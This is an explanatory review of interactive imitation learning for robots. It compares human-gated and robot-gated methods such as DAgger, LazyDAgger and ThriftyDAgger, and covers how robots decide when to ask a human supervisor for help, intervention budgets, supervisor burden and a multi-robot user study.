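# Robots that decide when to ask for help: interactive imitation learning with few human supervisors

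## Why learning robots ask people for help, and who decides when

Imitation learning is a way of programming a robot by example. A person steers the robot through a task repeatedly while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. A learning algorithm then uses the recording to fit a *policy*, a function that maps the current state to an action. In interactive imitation learning, the person stays on after the demonstrations. The robot attempts the task by itself, the person takes control when it has trouble, and the person's actions during that time become new training data. The person is called the *supervisor*, though in many simulations a program fills this role. An *intervention* is a period when the supervisor has control.

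In a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026, *Physical AI*) list human effort for supervision and resets among the drawbacks of practising on real hardware. They also note that fewer interventions save effort, but a robot that goes without necessary help may become unsafe or fail to finish its task. One line of research tries to ease this tension by letting the robot decide when to ask for help.

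### How small errors compound

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the demonstrations as a list of states and correct actions. It trains the policy to predict the action from the state, much as an image classifier is trained to predict a label from a picture. This kind of learning assumes that the model will be used on examples similar to those in its training set. A robot violates the assumption because its own actions determine which states come next. If a cloned driving policy steers slightly wide on a bend, the car ends up closer to the verge than it ever was in the demonstrations. The training data don't show how to get back, so the next error is likely to be larger. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound in this way and derived a bound on the resulting loss in performance that grows with the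 square of the task's length.

Write T for the number of steps in the task and ε for the probability that the cloned policy picks a wrong action in a state the expert visits. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of running policy π, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and let π* be the expert. Then for behaviour cloning

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an interactive method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), with a bound that grows only in proportion to T:

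J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′ + a constant.

Here ε′ is an error rate on the states that the learner's own policies visited during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

In a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 1 per cent, behaviour cloning can in the worst case make 100² × 0.01 = 100 extra mistakes, one at every step. For DAgger, if only disagreements with the expert count as mistakes, u is at most 1, so the number of extra mistakes is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1, plus the constant. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example, in which a program predicts a sequence and receives its own last output as its next input. The expected number of mistakes is then T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2, which is about 29 for the same values.

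The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε and ε′ are different quantities and 1 per cent may be harder to reach on the states the learner visits than on the expert's. The linear bound also requires a strongly convex loss function, enough rounds of training and, most importantly, a small u. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistake within a few steps, u stays small, but if one bad action ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and the advantage over behaviour cloning disappears.

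### The DAgger loop, and what it asks of a person

DAgger gets its training data from the places where the learner actually ends up.

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy attempts the task. In early rounds the expert's action may replace the policy's at a random fraction β of the steps, and β shrinks towards zero as training goes on.
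3. For every state visited in the attempt, the expert supplies the action that would have been right there.
4. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the algorithm finally keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, in which a human expert drove a kart on a track it could fall off. Policies that learned only from the expert's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps they had, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each. The lack of recovery examples was even clearer in their second game, Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no example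 of how to get away from one and often got stuck against it.

Step 3 is difficult when the expert is a person. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) collected up to 390,000 examples in each DAgger round in a car-racing simulator. The simulator runs at 30 control steps a second, so a person would have to steer for more than three and a half hours without a break to provide that many labels. Zhang and Cho used a rule-based program as the expert, and they warn that such constant operation easily exhausts a human.

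The labels get worse too. When β is zero, the person turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car, and people steer badly without feedback. When β is above zero, control switches back and forth at random and the person feels a lag in the controls. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues compare this to the way a pilot's overcorrections can set an aircraft oscillating.

### Human-gated and robot-gated control

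Their remedy, HG-DAgger, is *human-gated*, meaning that the supervisor watches the robot, takes control when it seems about to go wrong, steers without interruption until the situation is safe again, and hands control back. Only these stretches enter the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road, first in simulation and then with a real car and simulated obstacles. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 expert actions, and went through five more rounds of roughly 2,000 actions each. On the real car, behaviour cloning left the road six times and collided once, DAgger left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger did neither. The researchers concede that such small counts prove little. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily,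 while DAgger became erratic in the later rounds.

Human gating depends on someone watching the robot. Kelly and colleagues themselves rule it out where the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and react. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) add in *ThriftyDAgger* that it is impractical for a few people to watch many robots continuously, and that supervisors are unreliable judges of when a robot needs help and when it can take back control.

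In a *robot-gated* method, the robot, not the supervisor, decides when help is needed. It uses a *gate*, a rule that determines from its current state whether to ask for help or carry on, so the supervisor can do something else until a request comes. A gate that triggers requests too readily uses up the time it was supposed to save, while one that misses a problem leaves the robot without help because nobody is watching.

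### The first gates

The idea is older than DAgger. In Confidence-Based Autonomy, which Chernova and Veloso published in 2009, a robot could request a demonstration when its confidence fell below a threshold. Zhang and Cho added this idea to DAgger in SafeDAgger. They trained a small second network to predict, without consulting the expert, whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold τ. They set τ so that about a fifth of the initial examples counted as unsafe. When the network predicts a difference larger than τ, the expert drives, and only those states need labels.

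With this gate, even a purely cloned policy got round the test tracks in the simulator, with the expert program driving 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic. Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicts disagreement one second ahead and saw a similar trend. The advance warning is an improvement for a human driver, though one second is short notice for anyone who has looked away.

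In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) objected to the single threshold τ because any fixed value is too lax in some places or too strict in others. A small departure from the expert's action can cause a crash next to a wall, while a large one may do no harm on open ground. Their method trains an ensemble, which is several copies of the policy trained on the same data. The copies propose similar actions where data are plentiful and different ones where there are none, so the variance of their proposals measures how unfamiliar a state is. The robot acts only if this variance is low and the average proposal is close to the expert's action. The reasoning is that experts avoid danger, so a state missing from their demonstrations is more likely to be dangerous.

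Menda and colleagues compared the two halves of the rule on a simulated pendulum, with each set to leave the robot in control over an equally large set of states. Under the variance rule, those states were close to ones the robot had data on. Under the disagreement rule, they were scattered, and some were in often dangerous regions where the policy matched the expert by chance. HG-DAgger also supports variance as a warning sign. Kelly and colleagues recorded the ensemble's variance whenever a person took over, and used the average of the last quarter of those readings as a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold collided about twelve times as often per metre as cars that started below it.

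The full EnsembleDAgger rule is poorly suited to saving a person's time, because it needs the expert's action to check whether the robot agrees with the expert. Menda and colleagues say they were not trying to reduce queries within an episode, and *CubeDAgger* (2025), which still uses the method as its baseline, has the expert supply an action at every step. A rule that drops the comparison and uses only the ensemble's variance needs the expert only when that variance is too high.

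Both methods also allow control to flicker. If the same threshold starts and ends an intervention, a few corrective actions may bring the robot just below it, control returns, and moments later the robot is in trouble again. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, put a price on this. A *context switch* is a change of control from robot to supervisor, and it costs time and concentration: the person has to stop other work, get to the controls and understand the situation. Hoque and colleagues count the change back as well, and define the supervisor's burden as

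B = L·C + D,

where C is the number of changes of control, L the time each one takes, and D the number of actions the supervisor performs, at one time unit each. Ten interventions of two actions cost 20L + 20 units. Two interventions of ten actions contain the same amount of steering and cost 4L + 20. If a change of control takes ten units, that is 220 against 60.

LazyDAgger therefore uses two thresholds. An intervention begins when predicted disagreement rises above the higher threshold and ends only when actual disagreement falls below the lower one. As in a thermostat, the gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth. Ending an intervention requires no prediction, because the supervisor is already acting and the algorithm can compare the supervisor's action directly with the robot's. During training, LazyDAgger adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so that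 the recording covers more of the states around the difficulty.

On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger cut changes of control by 79, 56 and 46 per cent compared with SafeDAgger. Longer interventions can mean more work per call, however. On two of the three robots the total burden was lower only if a change of control took longer than about four or eight actions. Hoque and colleagues then tried the gates on a real two-armed robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with a person choosing where to pick and pull. The policy did not learn during these trials. The totals for ten attempts per method were:

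| Method | Successes | Changes of control | Supervisor actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no help | 0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger's gate | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger's gate | 8 | 21 | 43 |

Nine more supervisor actions came with six more successes, though ten attempts is a small sample. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot never asked for help, although its action was far from what the person would have done. LazyDAgger's two thresholds cannot prevent such failures because it uses the same test as SafeDAgger to start an intervention.

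Even a better predictor would leave some problems unsolved, because neither disagreement nor variance measures danger. In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot bringing an eating utensil close to someone's mouth. The robot may have seen that state many times, so variance is low, but there is still almost no room for error. Menda and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem for "bottleneck" states, where even an expert must pass close to danger to reach the goal. Disagreement can also be high when there is little danger. A gripper crossing empty space may take quite a different path from the person's and arrive just as well, while the same deviation during a grasp drops the object. ThriftyDAgger therefore also estimates the probability of failing the task.

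### When nobody is free

All these gates assume that someone will answer the robot's request. The LazyDAgger paper explicitly assumes that the robot can pause its task while control changes hands. That is reasonable when one attentive person supervises one robot handling a cloth on a table. With several robots, a request may arrive while the supervisor is helping another robot, and the robot that sent it has to wait in a queue.

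*Service time* is the time a supervisor spends on one intervention, and *waiting time* is the time between a robot's request and the start of help. In a *first-in-first-out* queue, robots get help in the order in which they asked. If three robots ask within a few seconds of each other and each needs two minutes of help, the third waits about four minutes. LazyDAgger's trade of longer interventions for fewer context switches looks less clearly good in this setting, since a longer intervention can also keep the next robot waiting.

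Helping robots in the order they ask also means that urgent requests can wait behind less urgent ones. A robot arm stopped above a half-folded cloth can wait four minutes with little harm, but a car stopped in a traffic lane needs help sooner. Anyone running a fleet with fewer supervisors than robots therefore has to decide which robots get attention and what happens to the rest.

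## ThriftyDAgger: asking within a budget

A supervisor who looks after several robots can get other work done only if each robot asks for help sparingly. In ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al., 2021), the user sets the rate in advance by choosing an *intervention budget*, α, which is the share of timesteps at which the user is willing to receive a request. At α = 0.01, a robot should ask about once every hundred steps.

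For the supervisor's burden, Hoque and colleagues adapt the formula from the LazyDAgger paper so that each round trip of control counts once:

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the expected number of times control passes from robot to supervisor in an episode, L is the time lost in changing over and back, measured in steps, and I is the expected number of actions the supervisor takes in each intervention. Ideally, the robot would learn to imitate the supervisor as closely as possible while B stayed under a fixed limit. That limit is hard to impose directly, so ThriftyDAgger restricts C instead. The reasoning is that if changing over takes much longer than helping, halving the number of interventions roughly halves the burden. The budget puts no limit on I.

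### Novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger triggers a request if the robot is in an unfamiliar state or if it is likely to fail from where it is.

ThriftyDAgger measures unfamiliarity, or *novelty*, with an ensemble, as EnsembleDAgger does. Five neural networks learn the policy, each from a different random resample of the supervisor's data. Each network proposes an action, which is a list of numbers such as how far to move along each axis. The algorithm takes the variance of each number across the five proposals and averages these variances. If the networks propose sideways movements of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the variance is 0.004. If they propose −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the variance is 0.5, and the robot has probably seen little data from that part of the task. Unlike EnsembleDAgger, ThriftyDAgger does not compare the robot's action with the expert's while the robot is in control.

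*Risk* is meant to cover familiar states that leave little room for error. It relies on a learned function Q(s, a), which estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy:

Q(s_t, a_t) = E[ Σ γ^(t′−t) · 1_G(s_t′) ], summed over all steps t′ from t onwards,

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

Here 1_G equals 1 in a goal state and 0 elsewhere, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Nobody knows the true value of Q, so a further network learns it from recorded steps. For each recorded step, training moves Q(s_t, a_t) towards the target

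1, if s_t is a goal state, or

γ · Q(s_{t+1}, π(s_{t+1})), if it is not,

by minimising half the squared difference, where π is the robot's current policy. States just before the goal acquire high values first. States that lead to them follow, and the estimates spread backwards through the task. A state from which the robot usually gets stuck leads mostly to other low-valued states, so its own value should stay low.

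Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999. A success 100 steps away still counts as 0.99, so Q is close to the probability of success. The drawback is that delay adds little to the measured risk. A robot that wastes 50 steps before succeeding is rated almost as safe as one that succeeds at once, even though every episode has a time limit.

To learn what failure looks like, the network needs examples of the robot acting alone. In simulation, the robot made ten unassisted attempts every 2,000 training steps. A physical robot made five attempts, of up to 100 steps each, every 500 training steps, so it may have spent as long practising alone as with a supervisor. Nobody has to steer the robot during these attempts, but someone may have to reset the equipment afterwards, and failures have to be tolerable. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) object in *Reward-DAgger* that collecting failures may be undesirable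 or infeasible in safety-critical work. The method also assumes that the system can recognise when it has reached a goal state.

In the method's favour, Q only has to separate risky states from the rest, which is easier than ranking every possible action, as it would have to for a robot learning by trial and error. Q is also least reliable in states unlike its training data, where the novelty test should trigger a request anyway. The project page of Hoque and colleagues shows both tests triggering requests early in training, on a task where a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. In one episode, the arm missed its grasp and ended up in a novel state. In another, the ring lay in an awkward position that the still weak policy handled badly, and the risk estimate triggered the request.

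### When control changes hands

While the robot is in control, it asks for help if

Novelty(s) > δ_h **or** Risk(s, π(s)) > β_h.

While the supervisor is in control, the robot takes over again only if

‖π(s) − π_h(s)‖² < δ_r **and** Risk(s, π(s)) < β_r,

where π_h(s) is the supervisor's action. The return rule is stricter in two ways: both conditions must hold, and β_r is lower than β_h. The gap between the two risk thresholds has the same purpose as LazyDAgger's.

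The budget sets both thresholds for asking. After each episode, the algorithm computes the novelty of every state the robot has visited and places δ_h at the (1 − α)-quantile, the value that a share α of those states exceeds. It sets β_h in the same way, using risk. With 5,000 visited states and α = 0.01, the 50 most novel states lie above δ_h. If future states resemble past ones, each test will be positive in about 1 per cent of them. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger have no such procedure, so in the same experiments Hoque and colleagues had to give them fixed thresholds of 0.008 and 0.015 on predicted disagreement, from which a supervisor could not easily predict how often the robot would ask for help.

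The thresholds for returning control don't depend on α. δ_r is the average squared difference between the robot's and the supervisor's actions on the states the supervisor visited, and β_r is the median risk over the states the robot visited. The median is a demanding standard because it keeps the robot from taking back control in the riskier half of those states. A higher quantile would shorten the interventions.

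The return rule does not check the ensemble's variance. In an unfamiliar state, the robot's average proposal may match the supervisor's action by chance, as Menda and colleagues saw on their pendulum. The rule could then return control to the robot, and the novelty test could trigger another request one step later.

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. The supervisor demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains the ensemble on the recording by behaviour cloning.
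2. The robot makes some attempts alone. The algorithm uses them, together with the demonstrations, to train Q and set the four thresholds.
3. Each new episode starts under the robot's control. At every step the algorithm applies the rule for asking or the rule for returning control, depending on who is in charge.
4. The supervisor's actions join the demonstrations, and the robot's actions go into a separate dataset.
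5. After the episode, the algorithm recomputes the thresholds, retrains the policy on the supervisor's actions only, and updates Q on both datasets.

### Peg insertion

The main experiment used the ring-and-cylinder task in a simulator. The arm had to grasp a ring that started in a random position and thread it over a fixed cylinder within 175 steps. Both the grasp and the threading are bottlenecks, where a small error ruins the attempt. A person gave 30 demonstrations, 2,687 actions in all, and then helped through a keyboard during 10,000 further steps, with α = 0.01. Behaviour cloning was trained on 45 demonstrations and got no later help. Afterwards, each policy made 100 attempts alone and 20 with help available.

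In the table below, the last column is the appendix's total of human actions minus the 2,687 from the demonstrations.

| Method | Success alone, of 100 | Success with help, of 20 | Interventions in training | Human-controlled steps, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 334 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 82 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 124 | 1,705 |
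| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 84 | 4,153 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 60 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 87 | 936 |

ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded without help more often than HG-DAgger's, even though a person chose when to step in under HG-DAgger. The gap was 16 points with 100 attempts each, or about 2.4 standard errors, so chance in the test attempts is unlikely to explain it. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because the step totals are consistent with only one training run per method.

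Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's requests were as informative as the moments a human expert would choose. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, that ThriftyDAgger's policy had more human actions to learn from. The human controlled the robot for 42 per cent of the training steps under ThriftyDAgger, compared with 17 per cent under HG-DAgger and 10 per cent under LazyDAgger. Because the policy learns only from human actions, it received 4,153 new examples under ThriftyDAgger and 1,705 under HG-DAgger. At its 17 per cent rate, HG-DAgger would have needed about 24,000 steps to collect as many as ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's new examples amount to about 46 more demonstrations, while behaviour cloning got only 15 more.

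The amount of human data cannot fully explain the results. SafeDAgger collected more human actions than LazyDAgger but did half as well, and ThriftyDAgger without the risk test reached 49 successes with only 936 human actions. The timing and length of interventions clearly also affect what the robot learns. But no other method had as much human data as ThriftyDAgger, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from its gate.

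The two stripped-down versions, one without the novelty test and one without the risk test, were meant to show that both tests are necessary. Removing either cut success from 73 to 49, but it also changed how long interventions lasted. They took about 49 steps with the full method, 43 without the novelty test and 11 without the risk test. Much of the risk estimate's benefit therefore seems to come at the end of an intervention, when it keeps the person in control for longer. The lower success without it may come from missed requests, shorter interventions or both. The novelty test appears to matter more for detecting trouble after training. With help available, the version without it failed in 8 of 20 attempts, and the version without the risk test failed in 2.

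The keyboard interface also removed the time pressure of real supervision. Whenever the person was in control, the simulator paused until they pressed a key, so a ring could not slip while they decided what to do.

### Block stacking, cable routing and a test by other researchers

ThriftyDAgger lost its lead over HG-DAgger on a harder simulated task, in which the arm had to place one cube on another with both in random positions. The robot succeeded alone in 52 of 100 attempts after ThriftyDAgger, 56 after HG-DAgger, 40 after LazyDAgger and 3 after SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger without its novelty test led to only 8 successes. By the same subtraction as before, the human had controlled 42 per cent of the training steps under ThriftyDAgger and 29 per cent under HG-DAgger, so the extra human actions brought no visible benefit.

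Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a physical da Vinci surgical robot, which had to lead a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. The policy's only input was colour images, 64 pixels on a side, and its output was movements of up to a centimetre in each direction. It started from 25 demonstrations and trained for 1,500 steps. Without help, the robot completed 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 10 with HG-DAgger. It completed none with behaviour cloning, though that method used only the original demonstrations. With help available, both interactive methods succeeded every time.

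This comparison is fairer than the one on peg insertion because the amounts of human data were close: 347 new actions for ThriftyDAgger and 301 for HG-DAgger. A difference of two attempts in fifteen is too small to separate the methods. The result does suggest that ThriftyDAgger can match human gating without anyone watching for trouble, which is useful even if its policies are no better. In one of the failures on Hoque and colleagues' project page, the robot stalled at the second peg, freed itself, passed all four pegs and then ran out of time. A risk estimate with almost no penalty for delay is poorly suited to detecting this kind of failure.

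In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) compared the methods again in a driving simulator, with a trained program as the expert. They stopped each robot-gated method after about 2,000 expert steps and averaged the results over five training runs. ThriftyDAgger's policy completed 58 per cent of test drives and EnsembleDAgger's 60 per cent. HG-DAgger's completed 61 per cent with only about 900 expert actions, although its expert also had to watch the other 1,100 steps. Behaviour cloning reached 33 per cent with 2,000 expert actions. On a second task, finding a way through rooms with doors, ThriftyDAgger did slightly better than EnsembleDAgger, at 42 per cent to 38. Cai and colleagues were testing their own competing method and used the same threshold for returning control in all the robot-gated methods, so their results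 may not show ThriftyDAgger at its best. Still, with equal amounts of expert data, adding a risk estimate to novelty made little difference.

### Whether requests stay within the budget

With α set at 1 per cent, the robot may request help at more than 1 per cent of steps. Each of the two tests, for novelty and risk, has a threshold that makes it positive in 1 per cent of past states, and either test can trigger a request. Together they flag between 1 and 2 per cent of those states, depending on how much they overlap. For peg insertion, Hoque and colleagues report rates of 1.15 per cent for novelty and 0.79 per cent for risk, and describe both as approximately within the budget. The supervisor has to answer both kinds of request, and the combined rate could be as high as 1.94 per cent.

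The robot can ask for help only while it is in control, so the fairest check is to divide the number of requests by the number of steps the robot controlled. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Task | Requests | Robot-controlled steps | Requests per 100 robot steps | Requests per 100 steps of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion, training | 84 | 5,847 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
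| Block stacking, training | 153 | 5,804 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Cable routing, training | 27 | 1,153 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Peg insertion, after training | 27 | 1,696 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Cable routing, after training | 6 | 919 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

During training, peg insertion stayed within the budget only if the rate of help requests is calculated over all steps, including those under human control. There were so many human-controlled steps that including them lowered the rate.

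In block stacking and cable routing, the robot asked for help on more than 2 per cent of its steps during training, although two tests at 1 per cent each should account for at most 2 per cent. The expected rate is even lower, because the quantiles are computed over states rather than requests. If the robot once spent 20 steps stuck in a risky position, all 20 states are in the record, but the next time it gets stuck there, it asks once and the supervisor takes over. The excess probably arose because the robot was meeting states that differed from those in the record.

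A larger change would push the rate much higher. Suppose a robot has visited 5,000 states when somebody replaces the lights, and each of the next 100 states is more novel than any of those. During that episode, all 100 exceed the threshold for asking. When the algorithm recomputes the threshold, 51 of the 5,100 states lie above it, so about half of the states under the new lights still trigger a request until retraining makes them familiar. The algorithm doesn't count the requests already made or stop the robot from asking once it has used up its budget. The budget is a forecast based on past states, so it is least accurate when conditions change, which is also when several robots in the same building are likely to need help at once.

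Setting the risk threshold at a quantile causes a different problem as the robot improves. However good the policy becomes, 1 per cent of its past states are still the riskiest 1 per cent. Suppose a poor policy's risk exceeds 0.95 in 1 per cent of states, and a good policy's risk exceeds 0.05 equally often. In familiar states, the poor robot would carry on at a 90 per cent chance of failure, while the good one would ask for help at 6 per cent. Cai and colleagues similarly criticise preset intervention rates for not adjusting as the robot becomes proficient. On a simulated road with traffic cones and a roadblock, they found that ThriftyDAgger still requested help at both obstacles after 4,000 training steps.

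The table partly supports this criticism. In peg insertion, the request rate was about the same after training as during it. In cable routing, it fell by more than two thirds, though the rate after training is based on six requests. Many of the peg-insertion requests were probably unnecessary. The policy succeeds alone in 73 per cent of attempts, so it should need rescuing in five or six out of 20, but the robot asked for help 27 times. When Li and colleagues tried ThriftyDAgger on a real arm in 2026, it also often asked for help during successful attempts.

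Hoque and colleagues suggest that a user might lower α at night, when fewer operators are available, or after training, when the policy is better. They tested only α = 0.01 and leave the effect of other values to later work. Lowering α after training makes sense because it corrects for the improvement that the quantile ignores. At night, though, a lower α makes the robot continue in states where it would have asked for help during the day, so the user accepts more failures in exchange for fewer calls. The algorithm does not report how many more failures to expect, although its risk estimates could provide a rough figure.

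### How much time the supervisor spends

Even a robot that kept exactly to its budget could occupy most of a person's day, because α does not affect how long each intervention lasts. In peg insertion, the 84 interventions under ThriftyDAgger averaged 49 steps, compared with 14 for HG-DAgger, 12 for LazyDAgger and 5 for SafeDAgger. In their driving experiment, Cai and colleagues set the quantiles so that novelty would prompt a request in 5 per cent of states and risk in 1 per cent, but the expert still drove for 21 per cent of the steps.

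The burden formula shows when long, infrequent interventions are worthwhile. Over the 10,000 training steps of peg insertion, the total burden is the number of interventions times L, plus the number of human-controlled steps. The figures below are calculated from the paper's tables. Hoque and colleagues did not measure L.

| Method | Total burden | If L = 10 | If L = 100 | Successful training episodes |
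|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 84L + 4,153 | 4,993 | 12,553 | 76 of 86 |
| HG-DAgger, not counting watching | 124L + 1,705 | 2,945 | 14,105 | 83 of 83 |
| SafeDAgger | 334L + 1,540 | 4,880 | 34,940 | 48 of 73 |
| LazyDAgger | 82L + 996 | 1,816 | 9,196 | 37 of 67 |

ThriftyDAgger places less burden on the supervisor than SafeDAgger when switching control to the supervisor and back takes more than about 10 steps in total. Participants in a later user study by Hoque and colleagues, with three simulated robots, took roughly two seconds per action, so 10 steps is about 20 seconds. A supervisor who has to stop other work and get to the controls could easily lose that much time.

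LazyDAgger has the lower total burden at any value of L, since it had slightly fewer interventions and far fewer human actions, but its robot failed in almost half of its training episodes. If the fleet is doing useful work while it learns, burden per successful episode is a fairer measure, and ThriftyDAgger's is lower when L is above about 25 steps, or 50 seconds. LazyDAgger also produced a weaker policy, which succeeded without help 48 times out of 100, compared with 73 for ThriftyDAgger, so its robot would need more help or fail more often later.

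If watching the robot adds no burden, ThriftyDAgger has a lower burden than HG-DAgger only when each changeover takes longer than about 61 steps, or two minutes. But HG-DAgger's supervisor also had to watch the 8,295 steps that the robot performed itself. If watching a step is at least 30 per cent as burdensome as performing one, ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden however short the changeover. ThriftyDAgger more than doubled the amount of steering, so the main argument for robot gating here is that it frees the person from watching.

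The length of interventions also limits how many robots one person can serve. During peg-insertion training, a robot needed a person for 42 per cent of the time, so three such robots would need about 1.25 people. After training, the share fell to 20 per cent, so three robots would keep one person busy for about 60 per cent of the time. One person could manage that on average, but robots would sometimes have to wait for help.

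## Three robots, one person: how long a robot waits for help

ThriftyDAgger's results with a single robot suggest that one person could supervise three and have time left over. Hoque and colleagues tested this in a user study with ten people aged 18 to 37, some of whom knew nothing about robotics. Each participant supervised three simulated arms doing the ring-and-cylinder task. Between requests for help, they played Concentration, a card game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards. The game stood in for work that needs sustained attention, such as writing a paper.

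A chime announced each request. The participant then left the card game, switched to the control screen and steered the robot by keyboard until the robot took back control. Robots that asked for help in the meantime joined a first-in-first-out queue. When the queue was empty, the control screen went black and the participant returned to the game. In each timestep, every robot working alone took one action, and the participant took one action for the robot being helped.

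Every participant used SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and the human-gated HG-DAgger, in random order, for 350 timesteps each. With the robot-gated methods this took a little over ten minutes. Under HG-DAgger, participants played no card game and watched videos of all three robots throughout. All four methods started from a policy trained on 30 demonstrations. To save time, Hoque and colleagues made the arms move twice as far per action as in the main experiment. This made the task easier, so they also added a little random noise.

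The averages per participant were:

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot actions | Task successes | Card pairs | Idle steps per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 834.4 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 700.7 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 719.2 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 793.2 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

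ThriftyDAgger led to 80 per cent more task successes and 58 per cent more card pairs than the next best method. It also kept closer to its budget than in the training runs. The robots asked for help on 1.0 per cent of the steps they controlled, the rate α = 0.01 is meant to produce.

If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations across participants, the lead in task successes is about five standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in idle time is much less certain. ThriftyDAgger's robots were idle for 11 fewer steps than LazyDAgger's, but the spread across participants was about 20 steps for both methods, so the gap is little more than one standard error.

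Shorter waits explain very little of ThriftyDAgger's lead in successes. Its fleet used 106 steps of human or robot action per success, compared with 184 for LazyDAgger, 202 for HG-DAgger and 312 for SafeDAgger. Without any waiting, LazyDAgger's robots would have had 111 more steps to act, enough for less than one more success at their usual rate. Where the help came and how long it lasted mattered more.

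The card scores partly reflect how much time each method left for the game. Participants spent 365 seconds steering robots under ThriftyDAgger, 415 under LazyDAgger and 448 under SafeDAgger, which left about 260, 194 and 165 seconds for playing cards and switching between the game and the robots. In that remaining time, they found 7.6 pairs a minute with ThriftyDAgger and 6.4 with each of the other two. About two thirds of ThriftyDAgger's advantage over LazyDAgger came from extra time and the rest from a faster pace. Surprisingly, SafeDAgger's participants found pairs as fast as LazyDAgger's, although they had more than twice as many interruptions.

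The burden of those interruptions did show in participants' ratings of mental demand and frustration. They rated each method on a scale from 1 to 5 after the last session. Both ratings were similar for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger and clearly higher for SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. Participants found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once under HG-DAgger. Under SafeDAgger, they felt that they could make little progress in the game and that the robots kept asking for help in very similar states. Because all the ratings came at the end, some participants were rating a method they had last used half an hour earlier.

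Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) found a similar split between performance and effort in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*. Their 39 participants watched videos from four or nine mobile robots and reported faults. In some sessions, notifications called them away to diagnose a robot fault or to type a message to a colleague. Neither interruption significantly affected how many faults they reported or how quickly, though response times excluded the time they were away. Both made the work feel harder, and the typing, which was unrelated to the robots, did so more. A robot's request is similarly unrelated to what a person is doing when they are playing cards or writing, so it may be the more tiring kind of interruption. Participants who watched nine robots also reported a smaller share of the faults than those who watched four. This fits the poor result of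 HG-DAgger, which had matched ThriftyDAgger when an expert supervised a single robot.

### What waiting meant in the study

A robot that had asked for help stood still until its turn came. Three robots running for 350 timesteps make 1,050 robot-steps. Under ThriftyDAgger, the robots worked autonomously for 793 of these steps, were under human control for 179 and waited for 77, or about 7 per cent of fleet time. They waited for 115 steps under SafeDAgger and 111 under LazyDAgger, about 11 per cent in each case.

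The average wait per request was 10 steps for ThriftyDAgger, 5 for SafeDAgger and 11 for LazyDAgger. These waits lasted roughly 20, 10 and 21 seconds, because the participant was steering another robot at about two seconds per action. SafeDAgger's short interventions kept each wait short, but its robots waited so often that they lost more time overall.

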